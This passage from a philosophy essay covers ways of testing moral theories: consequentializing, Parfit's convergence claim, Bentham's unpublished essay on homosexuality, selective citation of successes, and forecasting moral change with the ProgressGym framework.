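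This is a more permissive standard, as Eggleston acknowledges, so we need other considerations to choose between the theories that pass. Counting approved intuitions as full matches would make the score misleading, because the theory still implies that those intuitions are false. But approval can make a miss less damaging. If a society would teach its members a useful intuition whether or not it was true, their having it is weaker evidence that it is true.

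### Theories with the same verdicts

Even a perfect score can't distinguish between theories that give the same verdict in every case. A theory's full set of verdicts is sometimes called its extension, as in *Going Algorithmic*, and two theories can have the same extension but explain the verdicts very differently.

*Consequentializing moral theories* gives a recipe for producing such pairs. Take whatever a non-consequentialist theory considers relevant to whether an act is right, and make it relevant to how good the outcome is. Suppose a deontologist says that the surgeon must not kill one patient to save five. A consequentialist can reach the same verdict by giving each outcome this value:

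*V* = −(number of deaths) − *w* × (number of killings by the surgeon)

Operating has a value of −1 − *w* and refusing has a value of −5, so refusing is better if *w* is greater than 4. To copy an absolute ban on killing, the consequentialist can rank every outcome in which the surgeon kills below every outcome in which the surgeon doesn't.

The formula counts only killings by the surgeon because many deontologists think the surgeon also may not kill one person to stop someone else from killing five. The ranking of outcomes therefore depends on who is choosing. Traditional utilitarians would reject this because they rank outcomes the same way whoever is choosing.

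When the recipe works, the two theories assign the same verdict *f*(*x*) to every case. They have the same likelihood on any set of judgments, so more judgments won't change their relative odds.

Philosophers disagree about how widely the recipe works. According to *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Dreier holds that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts, while Brown argues that some theories have none. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* argues that the recipe fails for Kantian ethics and Aristotle's virtue ethics. Either it leaves out something relevant in these theories, so the verdicts differ, or it includes everything and the result is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism.

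Critics also object that the counterparts are gimmicky and don't explain enough, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentializing notes. A deontologist may say the operation is wrong because of what it does to the young man. According to the counterpart, it is wrong because the surgeon would bring about an outcome that is worse relative to the surgeon. A realist can think that only one of these explanations is true. Researchers could also score the theories on people's judgments about *why* acts are wrong, but the people in Mikhail's experiments were bad at explaining their own verdicts.

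#### Parfit's mountain

Derek Parfit made a similar claim about theories that nobody had designed to match. According to a review of *On What Matters* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his main argument is that the best versions of Kantian ethics, rule consequentialism and Scanlon's contractualism all agree about which acts are wrong. Parfit compared their supporters to climbers on different sides of the same mountain. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles*, report that he saw this convergence as encouraging evidence that he was on the right track.

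If Parfit is right that these three theories agree, a score of 95% for one applies to all three. Whether their agreement is further evidence depends on how it came about. Philosophers in all three traditions revise their theories when the verdicts clash with common intuitions, so the theories would tend to agree even if those intuitions were wrong.

Parfit did have an argument that doesn't rely on fitting cases. He thought the only principles everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept are those that would make things go best. If he was right, Kantians and rule consequentialists should agree about cases they have never considered. *Climb every mountain?* (2009) argues that Parfit's reasoning is unsound, partly because he misunderstood how rule consequentialists should account for different levels of acceptance of a moral code. For example, a rule against owning weapons might work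 well if everyone accepted it but badly if a tenth of the population didn't.

The convergence wouldn't include every theory. Act utilitarians judge each act by its own consequences, so they can still disagree with all three converging theories about the transplant case, and a poor fit with intuitions can still count against act utilitarianism.

### Predicting later moral views

In about 1785, Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that sex between men, then punishable by death in England, should not be a crime. He considered the harms that people blamed on it, such as a declining population, and found no good evidence for them. He never published the essay, and it didn't appear in full until 1978. England and Wales had decriminalized most private sex between men aged 21 and over in 1967.

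*A Bayesian Analysis Of When Utilitarianism Diverges From Our Intuitions* counts early acceptance of homosexuality as the kind of prediction we should expect from a correct moral theory. Making such a prediction is in some ways a harder test than predicting held-out judgments. Most people in 1785 would have rejected Bentham's acceptance of homosexuality, so it would have lowered his theory's score at the time. A theory can get credit for disagreeing with nearly everyone only if we compare it with judgments from another time or place. Bentham also couldn't have adjusted his theory to match the opinions of people who hadn't been born.

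But Bentham's success may be better evidence about Bentham than about utilitarianism. In a book published in 1785, William Paley, who also judged conduct by its effect on general happiness, condemned sex outside marriage because he thought it discouraged people from marrying. The principle yields a verdict on sexual behavior only when combined with factual beliefs about that behavior's effects, and Paley's beliefs differed from Bentham's.

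A theory's supporters may also cite only its successes. Suppose they make twenty controversial claims, and each has an independent 50% chance of becoming popular later for reasons unrelated to its truth. The chance that at least five become popular is over 99%, and a supporter who mentions only those five will make the theory's record look perfect. Utilitarians can cite Bentham on homosexuality and John Stuart Mill on votes for women, but Mill also defended despotism as a legitimate way to govern people he called barbarians. Kant condemned European conquests overseas, but he also condemned homosexuality and thought husbands superior to wives. A fair test would need a full list of each theory's controversial verdicts, compiled by someone who didn't know which had become popular.

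A theory's predictions can also come true partly because the theory persuaded people, and then their agreement is not an independent test of it. Bentham's unpublished essay can't have had much influence on the law, but Mill argued in *On Liberty* that society should leave people alone unless they harm others, and reformers used similar arguments in the 1950s and 1960s.

#### Forecasting moral change

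Researchers have begun to treat moral change as something a machine could learn to predict. ProgressGym, a framework released in 2024, uses nine centuries of texts and 18 language models that represent different periods. One of its tasks is to predict how values will change next from how they changed before. The simplest approach is to extend the past trend.

Testing such forecasts on the past is difficult because a model can already have been trained on the outcomes. The historical models in ProgressGym started as versions of Llama 3, a modern language model, and were then trained further on texts from their period. An eighteenth-century model made this way may still retain information about twentieth-century views. If it correctly "predicts" the acceptance of homosexuality, its success may come partly from Llama 3's original training.

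Even without this problem, a forecast would only describe what people will think. Someone in Germany in 1925 might have correctly predicted how attitudes toward Jews would change by 1938. That change was a moral disaster, and an ethical theory would have been worse for matching the later attitudes.

#### Better or only later?

Most of us think that opinion about homosexuality improved because we are judging by the standards we ended up with. Suppose that in every century a coin toss had settled each of ten moral questions. We would agree with all ten of today's answers and, on average, with five of the answers from any earlier century. Moral opinion would seem to have improved, although it had only changed at random. People in any other century would have had the same impression of their own answers.

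To avoid this, we can use Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment to compare opinion before and after it changed. We can check whether people later knew more of the relevant facts, had heard from those affected, and had less to gain from one answer. Later judgments about homosexuality meet these conditions better, because fears about population turned out to be baseless and gay people could increasingly speak for themselves without risking prison. In Germany, judgments got worse by the same conditions after 1933, when the government silenced those affected, spread lies about them and rewarded people who joined in persecuting them.

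Realists can treat a change that meets the conditions as evidence about moral truth, if they think better-informed and less partial people are more likely to find it. Constructivists can treat it as a step toward the judgments that define what is right. Error theorists see it only as a change in what people believe, however it came about.

Theorists could test their theories on future changes in opinion rather than on old examples whose outcome everyone knows. They would publish their theories' verdicts now on practices that most people accept, such as factory farming, which many utilitarians condemn. They would also have to state in advance what kind of change in opinion should count, so that nobody could later count a change produced by propaganda as a success. The disadvantage is the wait, which was about 180 years for Bentham's verdict.
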